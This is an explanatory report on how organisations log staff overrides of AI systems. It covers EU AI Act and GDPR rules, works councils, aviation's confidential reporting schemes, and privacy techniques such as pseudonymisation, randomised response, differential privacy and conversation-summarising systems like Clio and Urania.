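Lawmakers wrote a naming rule for only one kind of system, which is good evidence that they didn't intend it to apply to all of them. Some compliance guides go further than the law. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished guide from a company, lists the identity of the people involved in human oversight as a minimum requirement for every high-risk system. ComplianceAtlas treats a missing operator ID as a defect. An employer could follow such a checklist in the belief that the law requires it, and so collect the names of everyone who overrides its software.

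### Which duties apply now

None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Rules | In force on 5 December 2026? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
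| Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, for high-risk uses such as staff evaluation | No | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for regulated products such as medical devices | No | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act rules on transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR | Yes | 25 May 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | Only where countries have adopted national laws | Deadline was 2 December 2026 |

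If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties take effect, they will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

The European Commission may also reduce the duties for medical devices and some other products. By August 2027 it must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection and can therefore replace parts of the AI Act. It can limit Articles 12, 14 and 19, among others, but not Article 26.

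Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* lists duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents as in force since August 2026. It is unclear which systems these duties apply to today, because the rules the EU postponed include those that define a high-risk system.

An employer that records overrides by name today therefore can't justify the practice by saying the AI Act requires it. Even after 2027, that argument would work only for the records the Act requires.

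### What data protection law allows

The GDPR already applies to any override log that identifies an employee, even if the log replaces names with codes that someone can trace back to the employee. The AI Omnibus confirms that the AI Act doesn't take precedence over the GDPR. Three GDPR principles matter most here.

Purpose limitation means that an employer must state why it is collecting data and can't later use them in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. In the housing association example, a manager who used two-year-old overrides to appraise the clerk would probably break this rule if the association had collected them only to repair its software. Whether a new use is compatible depends partly on how closely it relates to the original purpose, what people could reasonably expect, and how it might affect them.

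The principle is weaker if the employer names staff appraisal as a purpose from the start. The employer would still need a lawful reason for ranking staff and would have to show that the ranking was necessary. That should be difficult, since raw override rates don't show who is careless.

Data minimisation means that the employer should usually remove names or replace them with codes before sharing the log with a developer. Storage limitation means deleting or anonymising the data once they have served their purpose. In 2021, the Garante found that Foodinho had breached both principles, according to Conformally's *Italian Data Protection Authority Garante Foodinho s.r.l*.

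The AI Act's six-month minimum leaves room to follow the storage rule, because the Act requires the organisation to keep the log but usually not to put names in it. A deployer could keep the technical events for a year and delete the link to individual staff much sooner.

Employees can also ask for a copy of their data. A doctor accused of overriding a system too often could request her entries and check whether her overrides were right. An employer must also tell staff what it collects about them and why, which provides much of the information that the AI Act's vague notice to workers leaves out.

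Data protection law doesn't keep records out of court, however. In a private lawsuit involving a Swedish building company, the other side wanted to see the company's staff register, which was kept for tax inspections. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a judge could order the company to produce such a register, but first had to weigh the employees' interests and consider whether less data would do. Judges could have to do the same before ordering a company to produce an override log.

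### Works councils and national rules on monitoring

Several countries give staff a say before monitoring begins. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology to monitor their behaviour or performance. The German courts have applied this rule to any technology that can monitor staff, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

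An override log with names would normally meet that test. The works council could accept the log on condition that managers never see individual override rates, or that only a named investigator can identify someone after a patient has been harmed. Such conditions could prevent a chilling effect better than a GDPR complaint, which often comes after someone has misused the data. But they require an elected works council, which many German workplaces don't have.

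Italy's Workers' Statute requires a union agreement or official permission for equipment that allows remote monitoring, and permits such equipment only for purposes such as safety or organising production. The statute makes an exception for tools that employees use to do their work. A hospital might argue that this exception covers its AI software, including the built-in log. Staff could reply that treating patients doesn't require a ranking of overrides. Even under the exception, the employer can use the data only if it has told staff how the tool works and how it monitors them, and has complied with privacy law.

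The AI Act leaves these protections in place. It also lets countries adopt rules on workplace AI that are more favourable to workers than its own.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's most specific rules cover people who work through apps. There are about 43 million of them, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers about their automated systems, let them contest decisions that affect their working conditions, and have a human review significant decisions (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

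The directive also bans platforms from using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a strike. That ban alone wouldn't have covered Deliveroo's ranking, which penalised strikers afterwards without predicting anything. The Bologna unions, who never learned the formula, would have benefited more from the directive's requirements that platforms explain their systems and assess, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment.

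The rule most relevant to refusal records protects the people who oversee these systems. They must have authority to override automated decisions, and countries must protect them from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing their job.

Most EU countries haven't put any of this into law. Only four met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, because Haász (2026) files *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* under those countries. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country turns it into national law, so couriers in the other countries usually can't sue a platform for breaking it. They can still use the GDPR and existing employment law.

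### One hospital log under both sets of rules

Suppose it is February 2029, and a private hospital in Germany has recently bought a new AI system that recommends drug doses. The system is a medical device that counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Suppose also that the Commission hasn't replaced any of the Act's logging rules for such devices. A doctor gives a patient a lower dose than the system recommends.

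| Field | Entry | Does the AI Act require it? | What the GDPR means for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and time | 4.2, 6 February 2029, 03:14 | Probably, to trace faults | The time could identify the only doctor on duty |
| Input | Weight 58 kg, poor kidney function | Probably, where needed to trace faults | Health data, so the strictest rules apply |
| Output | "Give 12 mg" | Probably | Keep it as long as monitoring requires |
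| Action | Override: 8 mg | Not expressly, but relevant to monitoring | Acceptable for finding faults |
| Reason | "Kidney result is from before dialysis" | No | Useful for repairs, but someone should remove personal details |
| Doctor | A. Keller | No | Needs its own justification |

The supplier asks for the month's overrides so it can look for faults. The hospital can send the version, output, action and reason, along with any patient data the supplier needs. It should leave out Dr Keller's name, and technical measures can reduce the remaining risk that someone identifies her.

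If the patient is harmed, the hospital has to find out what happened, including who chose the dose, but the AI log doesn't need to name the doctor. German law already requires doctors to document treatment in the patient's file, which the hospital must keep for ten years. An investigator can match that file to the log for this one patient without giving managers a list of every doctor's overrides.

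The chief physician then asks for such a list to find out who "doesn't trust the system". If the hospital told staff that the log was for patient safety, using it to rank them would probably be a new and incompatible purpose. The ranking would also need the works council's agreement. If the chief physician used another AI system to evaluate doctors from the list, that system could itself be high-risk, in which case the hospital would have to notify the doctors and assign someone to oversee it.

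The hospital must keep the automatic log for at least six months, and longer if dosing errors usually take longer to discover. If it stored Dr Keller's name to answer questions about recent doses, it should delete the name once those questions are settled, even if it keeps the rest of the entry.

If the same thing happened today, the AI Act wouldn't require the hospital to log the override, but the GDPR and the works council's rights would already limit how the hospital could use any log it kept.

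### Fewer limits in the United States

The United States has no general federal data protection law, so an American hospital that ranked its doctors by override rate would face fewer limits than a European one. Federal labour law protects most private employees who strike or complain together, but it doesn't cover independent contractors, and delivery apps usually classify their couriers as contractors. It also offers little protection to a doctor who acts alone in disagreeing with software.

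Some states go further. New York requires private employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. California's privacy law gives employees of larger companies access to their data and limits collection to what is reasonably necessary. The Right to Override Act would protect clinicians more directly, but it is only a bill, and California's governor vetoed AB 2575.

### Why regulators want logs and workers want limits

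According to recital 71 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lawmakers wanted logs so that authorities could check whether a system complies with the Act and keeps working properly after sale.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that a power to override means little unless someone can later examine whether the person could meaningfully have intervened. For example, a log showing that a doctor had 90 recommendations to approve in an hour would suggest that she couldn't have meaningfully intervened.

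Records can also count against the people who oversee AI systems. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely they followed their instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. This adds to the pressure to agree with the AI, which the mock jurors' verdicts on radiologists suggested.

Workers' groups object mainly to employers using such data without explaining how or letting workers challenge the result. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) called on governments to adopt the Platform Work Directive urgently, and Simet and Bacciarelli describe people who can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates their accounts. The Bologna unions wanted Deliveroo to consider the reasons behind its records, not to stop keeping them, and this might have required it to record more. To be treated more fairly, a courier would then have had to give up some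 privacy by telling the company that she was on strike or had a sick child.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a regulator can check most of what it needs without letting managers see who overrode what. The gap in protection from reprisals is more serious. EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act, but a doctor who changes a dose as part of her job isn't reporting a breach. The Platform Work Directive would protect someone who overrides a delivery app's decision to suspend a courier, but the AI Act has no equivalent protection for the doctor.

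## Confidential reporting in aviation

A pilot who reports her own mistake has a good deal of protection from reprisals, unlike a European doctor who overrides an AI system. For 50 years, American aviation has collected reports from people the regulator could punish for what they describe. Many airlines also monitor recordings of every flight, much as an override log records every time someone rejects an AI system's advice. Neither practice involves AI, so they provide indirect evidence about override logs.

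### How NASA handles a report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

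The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and brought in NASA to run it. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so they had an obvious reason not to report their own mistakes to it. NASA, which has neither power, opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 with FAA funding.

Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and flies below her assigned altitude. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens if she reports it:

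1. She fills in a form online or on paper. Her name and contact details go on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it.
3. If the chart could mislead other pilots, NASA can send a warning, without names, to whoever is able to correct it.
4. An analyst may phone her to clarify what happened.
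5. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy. It also removes anything else that could identify her or the people she mentions.
6. NASA destroys the original report. The version without names may go into a public database.

NASA can identify the person who filed a report for long enough to ask her questions, but afterwards it keeps little that a court could demand. The FAA states that nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA has an interest in saying so, but pilots would probably have heard about a serious breach.

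The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In its early days it averaged about 400 a month. This growth doesn't prove pilots have become more trusting, because they can now file online and some organisations forward copies of their internal reports. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded many flights.

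### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA won't use the pilot's report to penalise her, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But it might learn about the altitude mistake from another source, such as a controller. It could then still find that she broke the rules, but it would not fine her or suspend her licence if she met four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
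- The FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

The last condition gives pilots a selfish reason to report quickly, and the stamped strip proves that they did. The same reward would be hard to offer in an AI reporting scheme, because a nurse who overrides a bad recommendation usually hasn't broken any rule, so there is no penalty to waive. She needs her employer to promise not to mark her down for the override. The FAA's waiver doesn't give pilots that kind of protection, because it covers only the FAA's own penalties.

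The strip itself would be easier to copy. NASA gives the proof to the reporter and keeps none. A hospital could likewise give the nurse a receipt showing which recommendation she overrode and when, and leave her name out of its log. She could show the receipt if a patient was harmed, but a manager couldn't use it to rank her against her colleagues.

### Flight recordings and the gatekeeper

Flight data monitoring is a closer parallel to an override log, because the pilot doesn't choose what to report. Some aircraft recorders store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. The airline's software searches these measurements for events outside set limits, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees or a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004).

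The first stage of processing hides anything that could identify the crew. A team from the airline and its pilots then checks whether each event really was abnormal. For example, an aircraft that seems to have drifted off its approach may have been switching to a parallel runway. NaviHealth's variance figures needed a similar check.

Airlines mostly study the events in bulk. If many crews descend too fast at one airport, the approach procedure may be at fault. The FAA considers this combined data more useful than detailed data from a single flight for finding the causes of systemic problems.

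The team sometimes needs to ask the crew why something happened, such as why an aircraft banked by 60 degrees. Only a gatekeeper, usually a working pilot chosen by the pilots' association, can link the event to the crew, and only for a limited time. The airline can't question a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper normally calls the pilot.

Allegheny's hotline staff might have worried less under this arrangement, because a colleague they trusted would have asked them about a puzzling override, and the analytics team wouldn't have known whose it was.

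### Can anyone use the data for discipline?

Under an American rule from 2001, the FAA may not use data from an approved monitoring programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines and pilots' associations had said they would stop participating without such a rule. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency originally wanted to keep the right to use the data for "remedial" enforcement, but dropped this plan after most commenters objected. In return, airlines with approved programmes send the FAA combined statistics.

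The rule restrains the regulator but not the employer. The airline holds the data on individual flights, so its pilots depend largely on their union's agreement for protection. Pilots without a union may have a weaker gatekeeper or none. A 2026 FAA filing confirms that the programmes are still voluntary.

European Union Regulation 376/2014 binds employers. An aviation company may not use reports of safety incidents to attribute blame, and it may not penalise an employee for what a report contains. It may show names to staff outside the team that handles reports only when an investigation makes this absolutely necessary. If disciplinary proceedings begin anyway, nobody can use the report against the person who wrote it or anyone it mentions.

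These protections don't cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk that amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility. Because they apply to reports, they might not cover a flight recording that nobody has reported.

Each company must consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules on fair treatment, and each country must appoint a body that hears complaints from staff. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that 11 countries had not appointed one, so employees there had no designated body to enforce their right not to suffer for reporting.

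### Does protection increase reporting?

Several countries have before-and-after figures. None has a comparison group, and most have an obvious rival explanation.

| What changed | What happened to reports | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1997: the authority had to disclose reports | Half as many in 1998 as in 1996 | Other causes possible |
| Netherlands, 2000: police action against three controllers | Controllers' reports fell by 50% | Figure comes from the aviation industry |
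| Denmark, 2001: confidentiality and immunity | Flight reports rose by more than 75% | Reporting also became compulsory |
| United States, 2008–2010: new programme for controllers | From at most 1,689 a year to 8,474 | Controllers already had some protection |
| European Union, 2015: Regulation 376/2014 | From just over 200,000 a year to 291,458 in 2019 | More organisations had to report |

The Danish authority had to disclose the contents of reports under the country's freedom of information law. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). This is the clearest case of reporting falling after a loss of confidentiality. The number of safety incidents is unlikely to have halved in two years, though a change in how the authority counted them could have contributed to the fall in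 reports.

In the Dutch case, a Delta airliner abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998 because a jumbo jet was being towed across the runway. A court later found three controllers partly to blame but didn't punish them. Flight International dates the prosecution to 2000. Moxon reported that the head of the Dutch air traffic control agency said, "We are still suffering because of it." If the account is right, a prosecution can discourage reports even when it ends without a penalty.

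In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports and protected reporters from prosecution, but it also made it illegal not to report. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives the rise in reporting as more than 75% but doesn't state the baseline year. If the baseline was the low level of 1998, a 75% rise would have brought reporting back to only about 88% of the 1996 level. In that case, much of the apparent gain would have been a recovery from the drop that disclosure caused.

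The American figures come from two protected reporting systems. Controllers could already report directly to NASA before 2008, but they never sent it more than 1,689 reports a year between 2001 and 2011. Under the newer Air Traffic Safety Action Program, local committees investigate and resolve reports, following rules the FAA agreed with the controllers' union. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) puts the program's 2010 total at 8,474 reports. Controllers may have trusted the new rules more, or they may have expected someone to act on their reports. Allegheny's staff had given up on feedback partly because they rarely heard back, so a promise of confidentiality alone might not have changed their minds.

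Reports can also fall because safety has improved. A programme that collects reports for 292 members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests the season, better safety and less willingness to report as possible reasons. As with the hospital's flags, the count alone isn't enough to tell which of these reasons apply.

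The two falls in reporting are more persuasive evidence than the three rises. New rules usually come with publicity, training and new duties, all of which can increase reporting, but Denmark's disclosures and the Dutch prosecution came with none of these. The falls suggest that people probably report less when they see that a report or an incident can be used against them. They don't reliably show how much AI feedback would increase if employers promised protection.

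### Who would play NASA's part for AI?

NASA is independent of the aviation regulator, which is the organisation pilots have most reason to fear. The nurse mainly fears her employer, so a different body might suit her. An AI regulator that can fine the hospital but not the nurse could be a reasonable recipient for her reports, but a nursing board would be a poor one because it can take away her licence.

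The software's supplier would also be a poor choice, because the hospital is its customer and the supplier may want to blame the nurse if a patient sues. A university or a professional association could do the job if it had staff who understood both nursing and the software, just as NASA's analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.

NASA also runs a version for railways, in which a peer review team reads summaries without names and may recommend that the railway company make changes. An AI scheme would need something like this, because many faults come from how one employer has set up its software. If reports went only to a national database, a hospital might never correct a setting that hides patients' allergies.

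But the nurse's override is in the hospital's log before she writes to anyone. Reporting to an outsider protects her explanation but doesn't stop her manager from counting her overrides. The hospital would also need a gatekeeper who controls the link between codes and names. In Germany, a works council could make this a condition of its agreement. Elsewhere, an employer could promise it, but an administrator who can still open the original log could get around that promise. A law like the EU's aviation rule would help because it would forbid the employer from using the names even if it could see them.

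The European Commission's evaluation found that colleagues can still work out who is involved from the circumstances described in a report, especially in small organisations.

Employers could pool their reports, as ACSF's members do. Those 292 members sent 1,072 reports in six months, fewer than four each on average, so most would have had too few to reveal a trend on their own. Pooling could keep the software's developer from identifying a dental practice with three staff, but the dentist would probably still recognise a case involving the receptionist. Mathematical protections have a similar problem with very small groups.

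Pilots also have a personal reason to report problems, since a pilot who says nothing about a misleading chart could die because of it. Many AI users, such as a clerk who notices a bad repair ranking, face no such danger. AI schemes may therefore need to make reporting easier than aviation does, even if they protect people who report just as well.

### Reporting schemes for AI in 2025 and 2026

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to let certain employees report catastrophic risks anonymously. The reports go to the developer itself, with no outside body receiving them as NASA does in aviation. The law covers employees who work on the models' risks, but not the nurses and clerks who use AI at other organisations.

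In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a confidential online channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can use it to report outside their company, but most overrides don't involve a breach.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a broader scheme modelled on how software companies handle security bugs. Developers would accept reports of flaws from outsiders, promise not to take legal action against people who follow agreed rules, and share the reports through a coordinating centre. A clerk who noticed that a system always ranks damp too low might be able to report it under this scheme. But the promise would come from the developer, so her employer could still count her overrides.

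## Technical ways to record refusals without exposing users

An employer that wants staff to object freely could build its log so that nobody can easily count one person's overrides. The methods range from deleting a column from the log to adding measured amounts of random error, and most also make the software's faults harder to find. The evidence on how well they work comes from similar settings, mainly surveys about sharing medical or salary data and systems that summarise chatbot conversations.

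### Names, dates and codes

Each of the four simplest protections still lets someone identify the housing clerk who changed the priority of a damp bedroom to urgent at 16:52.

| Protection | Who can still identify her | What oversight loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user field | Anyone with the staff rota | Whether ten complaints came from one person or ten | Someone matches the time to the rota |
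| Delete entries after 30 days | Anyone with access during those 30 days | Faults that appear only a few times a year | Copies survive in backups and exports |
| Replace names with codes | Whoever holds the key to the codes | Very little | One recognised entry exposes the rest |
| Give the key and the entries to different people | The two holders together | Speed, since each enquiry needs both of them | Both holders answer to the same boss |

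Rounding the time helps with the rota, because "14 March, afternoon" could describe several clerks.

Short retention makes rare faults hard to recognize as patterns. If the software mishandles a certain kind of request twice a year, a 30-day log will almost never contain both examples, so each will look like a one-off. A court can also order a company to stop deleting logs, as happened to OpenAI in the New York Times case.

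Replacing names with codes can still expose a clerk, because anyone who recognizes one entry can identify the rest under the same code. Suppose the log holds 47 overrides by "clerk 0381". A manager who remembers a clerk named Lindqvist complaining about the case of a baby with asthma can find that entry and learn who made the other 46. Giving every clerk a new code each month would limit the exposure to one month's entries, but engineers could no longer tell whether complaints in April and May came from the same person.

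Some software makes the codes by running usernames through a standard formula called a hash. A manager with a list of 12 staff can run each name through the same formula and match the results to the codes. To prevent this, the formula needs a secret key that the manager doesn't have, which is another reason to have someone else hold the key, much as aviation's gatekeepers do.

### What typed reasons and rare cases give away

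None of this hides the clerk's typed reason, which mentions the baby's asthma and her complaints to Dan.

Anthropic's system for summarising conversations, Clio, includes a five-point scale for how easily a text identifies someone. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, give a score of 1 to text that points to an individual and 5 to text that points to nobody. The lowest score they accept is 3, which means the text might narrow the writer down to a few thousand people. That threshold is reasonable for a chatbot with millions of users, but on a repairs desk with 12 people, a habitual spelling mistake could be enough for the manager to identify the writer.

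Rare cases can also reveal who refused, even without any typed text. If only one clerk deals with tenants who need oxygen equipment at home, every override involving oxygen identifies her. Engineers may need those entries most, because software often does badly on rare cases.

Automatic redaction is unreliable. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had small language models summarise 100 invented medical conversations while leaving out identifying details. Of the summaries by the Claude model they tested, 53% still revealed the patient's gender and 49% revealed the illness. A colleague could easily recognise a patient from those two facts together, even though neither names anyone.

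A better method is to give the refusal form one box for what the software got wrong ("ignored a child's breathing problem in a damp home") and another for anything else, which the engineers wouldn't see. The clerk filling in the form may still write a person's name in the first box, so someone has to check it.

### When a group total exposes one person

An employer can also show managers only totals for groups of at least a set size, such as ten people, but a manager can sometimes work out one person's overrides by comparing two reports. Suppose a report for 12 people shows 7 overrides. The manager runs it again without Lindqvist, perhaps by filtering out everyone who was on leave that Friday, and the total drops to 4, which reveals that she made the other 3.

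Both groups met the minimum, so the rule didn't prevent this. Staff changes can have the same effect, because the manager can compare the totals from before and after someone joins. A total can even expose everyone at once, as when a report shows that 12 out of 12 people overrode the system at least once.

Hiding small numbers doesn't always protect users. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system withholds the last figure because it is too small, but anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to an identifiable person, which is far more likely in an office than among Anthropic's millions of users.

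Fixed groups and fixed reporting dates would prevent most of these subtractions, but the employer would have to switch off the dashboard's filters, which managers may dislike. Reviewers would also lose information about small units. If four agency staff work the night shift, their overrides are either left out or combined with the day shift's, and either way reviewers can't see the software's night-time errors.

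### Answers that are random half the time

Randomised response protects people even from whoever keeps the log. Suppose a chatbot company wants to know how many of its 10,000 users rejected a reply last week. Each user's phone tosses a virtual coin and sends the true answer if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

If 1,000 users (10%) rejected an answer, the company should receive about 3,000 yeses:

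- About 5,000 phones answer truthfully, and 10% of them send yes, which makes 500.
- The other 5,000 answer at random, and half of them send yes, which makes 2,500.

The company therefore sees 30% yes. It knows that random answers alone contribute 25 percentage points, and that the remaining 5 come from the half who answered truthfully, so it doubles them:

estimated share who refused = 2 × (share of yeses − 25%) = 2 × (30% − 25%) = 10%

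A yes from one user is weak evidence that they rejected an answer. Only about 750 of the 3,000 yeses come from people who did, 500 who answered truthfully and 250 whose random answer happened to be yes. Seeing a particular user's yes should therefore raise the estimated chance that they rejected an answer from 10% to 25%.

This method makes the estimate less accurate. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is 2 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ number of people). For 10,000 people that is about 0.9 percentage points, so the company will usually get an estimate between 8% and 12%. For 100 people it is about 9 points, so the estimate could easily be 0% or 25%.

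Asking again weakens the protection. If the phone tossed new coins every day for 20 days about the same refusal, someone who had refused would send about 15 yeses and someone who hadn't would send about five. The phone can avoid this by saving its first answer and sending that each time.

Many overrides can't be protected this way. The housing association has to know that the damp bedroom is now urgent, or nobody will visit. The method also measures only how often users refuse, which doesn't give an engineer enough information to repair a model.

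Randomized response could, however, measure how many staff accept outputs they think are wrong, which an override log never records. A hospital group with 10,000 staff could ask, "In the past month, did you accept an output that you thought was wrong?" People would have less reason to lie, because a coin flip might have determined their yes. But they would have to trust the coin flip, and trust their managers to understand that a quarter of the staff who had not accepted such an output would also be recorded as saying yes.

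### Differential privacy and the size of the group

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much one person's record can affect published results. If two datasets are identical except for one person's record, the probability of publishing any particular result may differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. Some versions also allow a tiny probability that the limit fails.

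In the coin example, someone who refused sends yes 75% of the time and someone who didn't sends it 25% of the time. These rates differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that ε can range from 0 (perfect privacy) to infinity (no privacy). A company that calls its system "differentially private" without giving ε therefore tells users very little about how well it protects them.

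The coin toss is an example of the local model, in which each person's device adds randomness to the answer before sending it. In the central model, the organisation collects the true answers and adds random noise only to what it publishes. The central model is much more accurate, but *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) points out that hackers and insiders may be able to get at the true answers. In an office, the insider might be the clerk's manager.

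The table gives the standard error when estimating what share of a group refused, with ε at 1.1 in both models and 10% refusing.

| People in the group | Local model | Central model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 0.01 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 1.3 points |
| 12 | 26 points | 11 points |

When each person is counted only as having refused or not, the noise in the central model is typically about 1.3 people, however large the group is. That is trivial for a big service and might be tolerable for a team of 12. Publishing the number of overrides requires more noise. If one clerk might make up to ten a month, the noise has to be large enough to hide all ten, so its typical size rises to about 13 overrides. That would stop a manager from working out that Lindqvist made 3, but it would also make the published total useless, since the true total is only 7.

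Each new report also weakens the protection. If a team's figures come out monthly, the limits multiply, so a factor of 3 for one report grows to 3^12, or more than 500,000, after a year. Differential privacy therefore suits a service with many thousands of users but not a small team, where the noise either makes the figures useless or gives individuals too little protection.

### Clio and Urania

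Engineers can't tell from percentages what went wrong, so AI companies have built systems that summarise large numbers of conversations without anyone reading them. Two of these systems, Clio and Google's Urania, weren't designed for refusal records, but both could process conversations in which users reject an answer.

Clio has four layers of protection. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information. Clio then groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a description of each group, again leaving out private details, and another model removes any description that still contains them. A company could use Clio to learn that many users were correcting notice periods in tenancy advice, without reading any tenant's letter about her depression.

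Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information by the five-point scale, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. A language model did the scoring, and it had been right on 98% of a separate test set. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding rare but possibly very serious events. If only one user notices that a chatbot gives a dangerous dose, the filtering that protects that user will also drop the complaint.

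Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it, each on about 250,000 conversations. Misleading categories are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The appendix warns that if researchers ask Claude for a criticism of every conversation, it will find one, however small. A company that asked an AI model what each user had objected to could therefore record objections that some users never made.

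Researchers disagree about how well Clio protects people from a determined attacker. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to examine the results of the outside studies, and the specialists couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio and showed that planted conversations could make it reveal an invented patient's illness. The attack worked much less often in larger datasets but still succeeded on a few targets among 100,000 conversations.

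Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because it announces which dates it sampled only after a study ends. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details earlier. One of those colleagues, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped create Urania, so he has an interest in the comparison. The experiment is still good evidence that combining several imperfect filters doesn't guarantee privacy.

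*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds differential privacy to the grouping of conversations, the group sizes and the choice of keywords. The model that writes the final description receives only the keywords, not the conversations. The paper compares the results with those of a simplified imitation of Clio.

| Setting | Topics shared with the non-private version | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
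| Weakest privacy tested | 72% | About 3,700 |
| Strongest privacy tested | 8% | About 300 |

Language models acting as judges chose Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time, but when they scored each version separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues' own examples reflect less well on Urania than the judges' choices do. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the imitation of Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A label like that would not help an engineer find out why damp ranks too low.

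Liu and colleagues also tested whether an observer could tell if one sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty, the observer scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the other system, a small difference. The test used an ε of 21, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of more than a billion depending on whether the conversation is included. The formal guarantee provides almost no protection at that setting, so it doesn't explain why the observer did little better than guessing.

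Much stronger privacy settings are possible with enough data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept ε at or below 0.04, so one conversation could change the chance of any result by at most about 4%. They still found hundreds of distinct topics, although the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests.

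That limit applies to each conversation, so for someone with 50 conversations in the data, ε could reach 2, which allows a factor of about 7. Google still holds the original conversations, so Urania protects users from people who read the results but not from a court order or a break-in.

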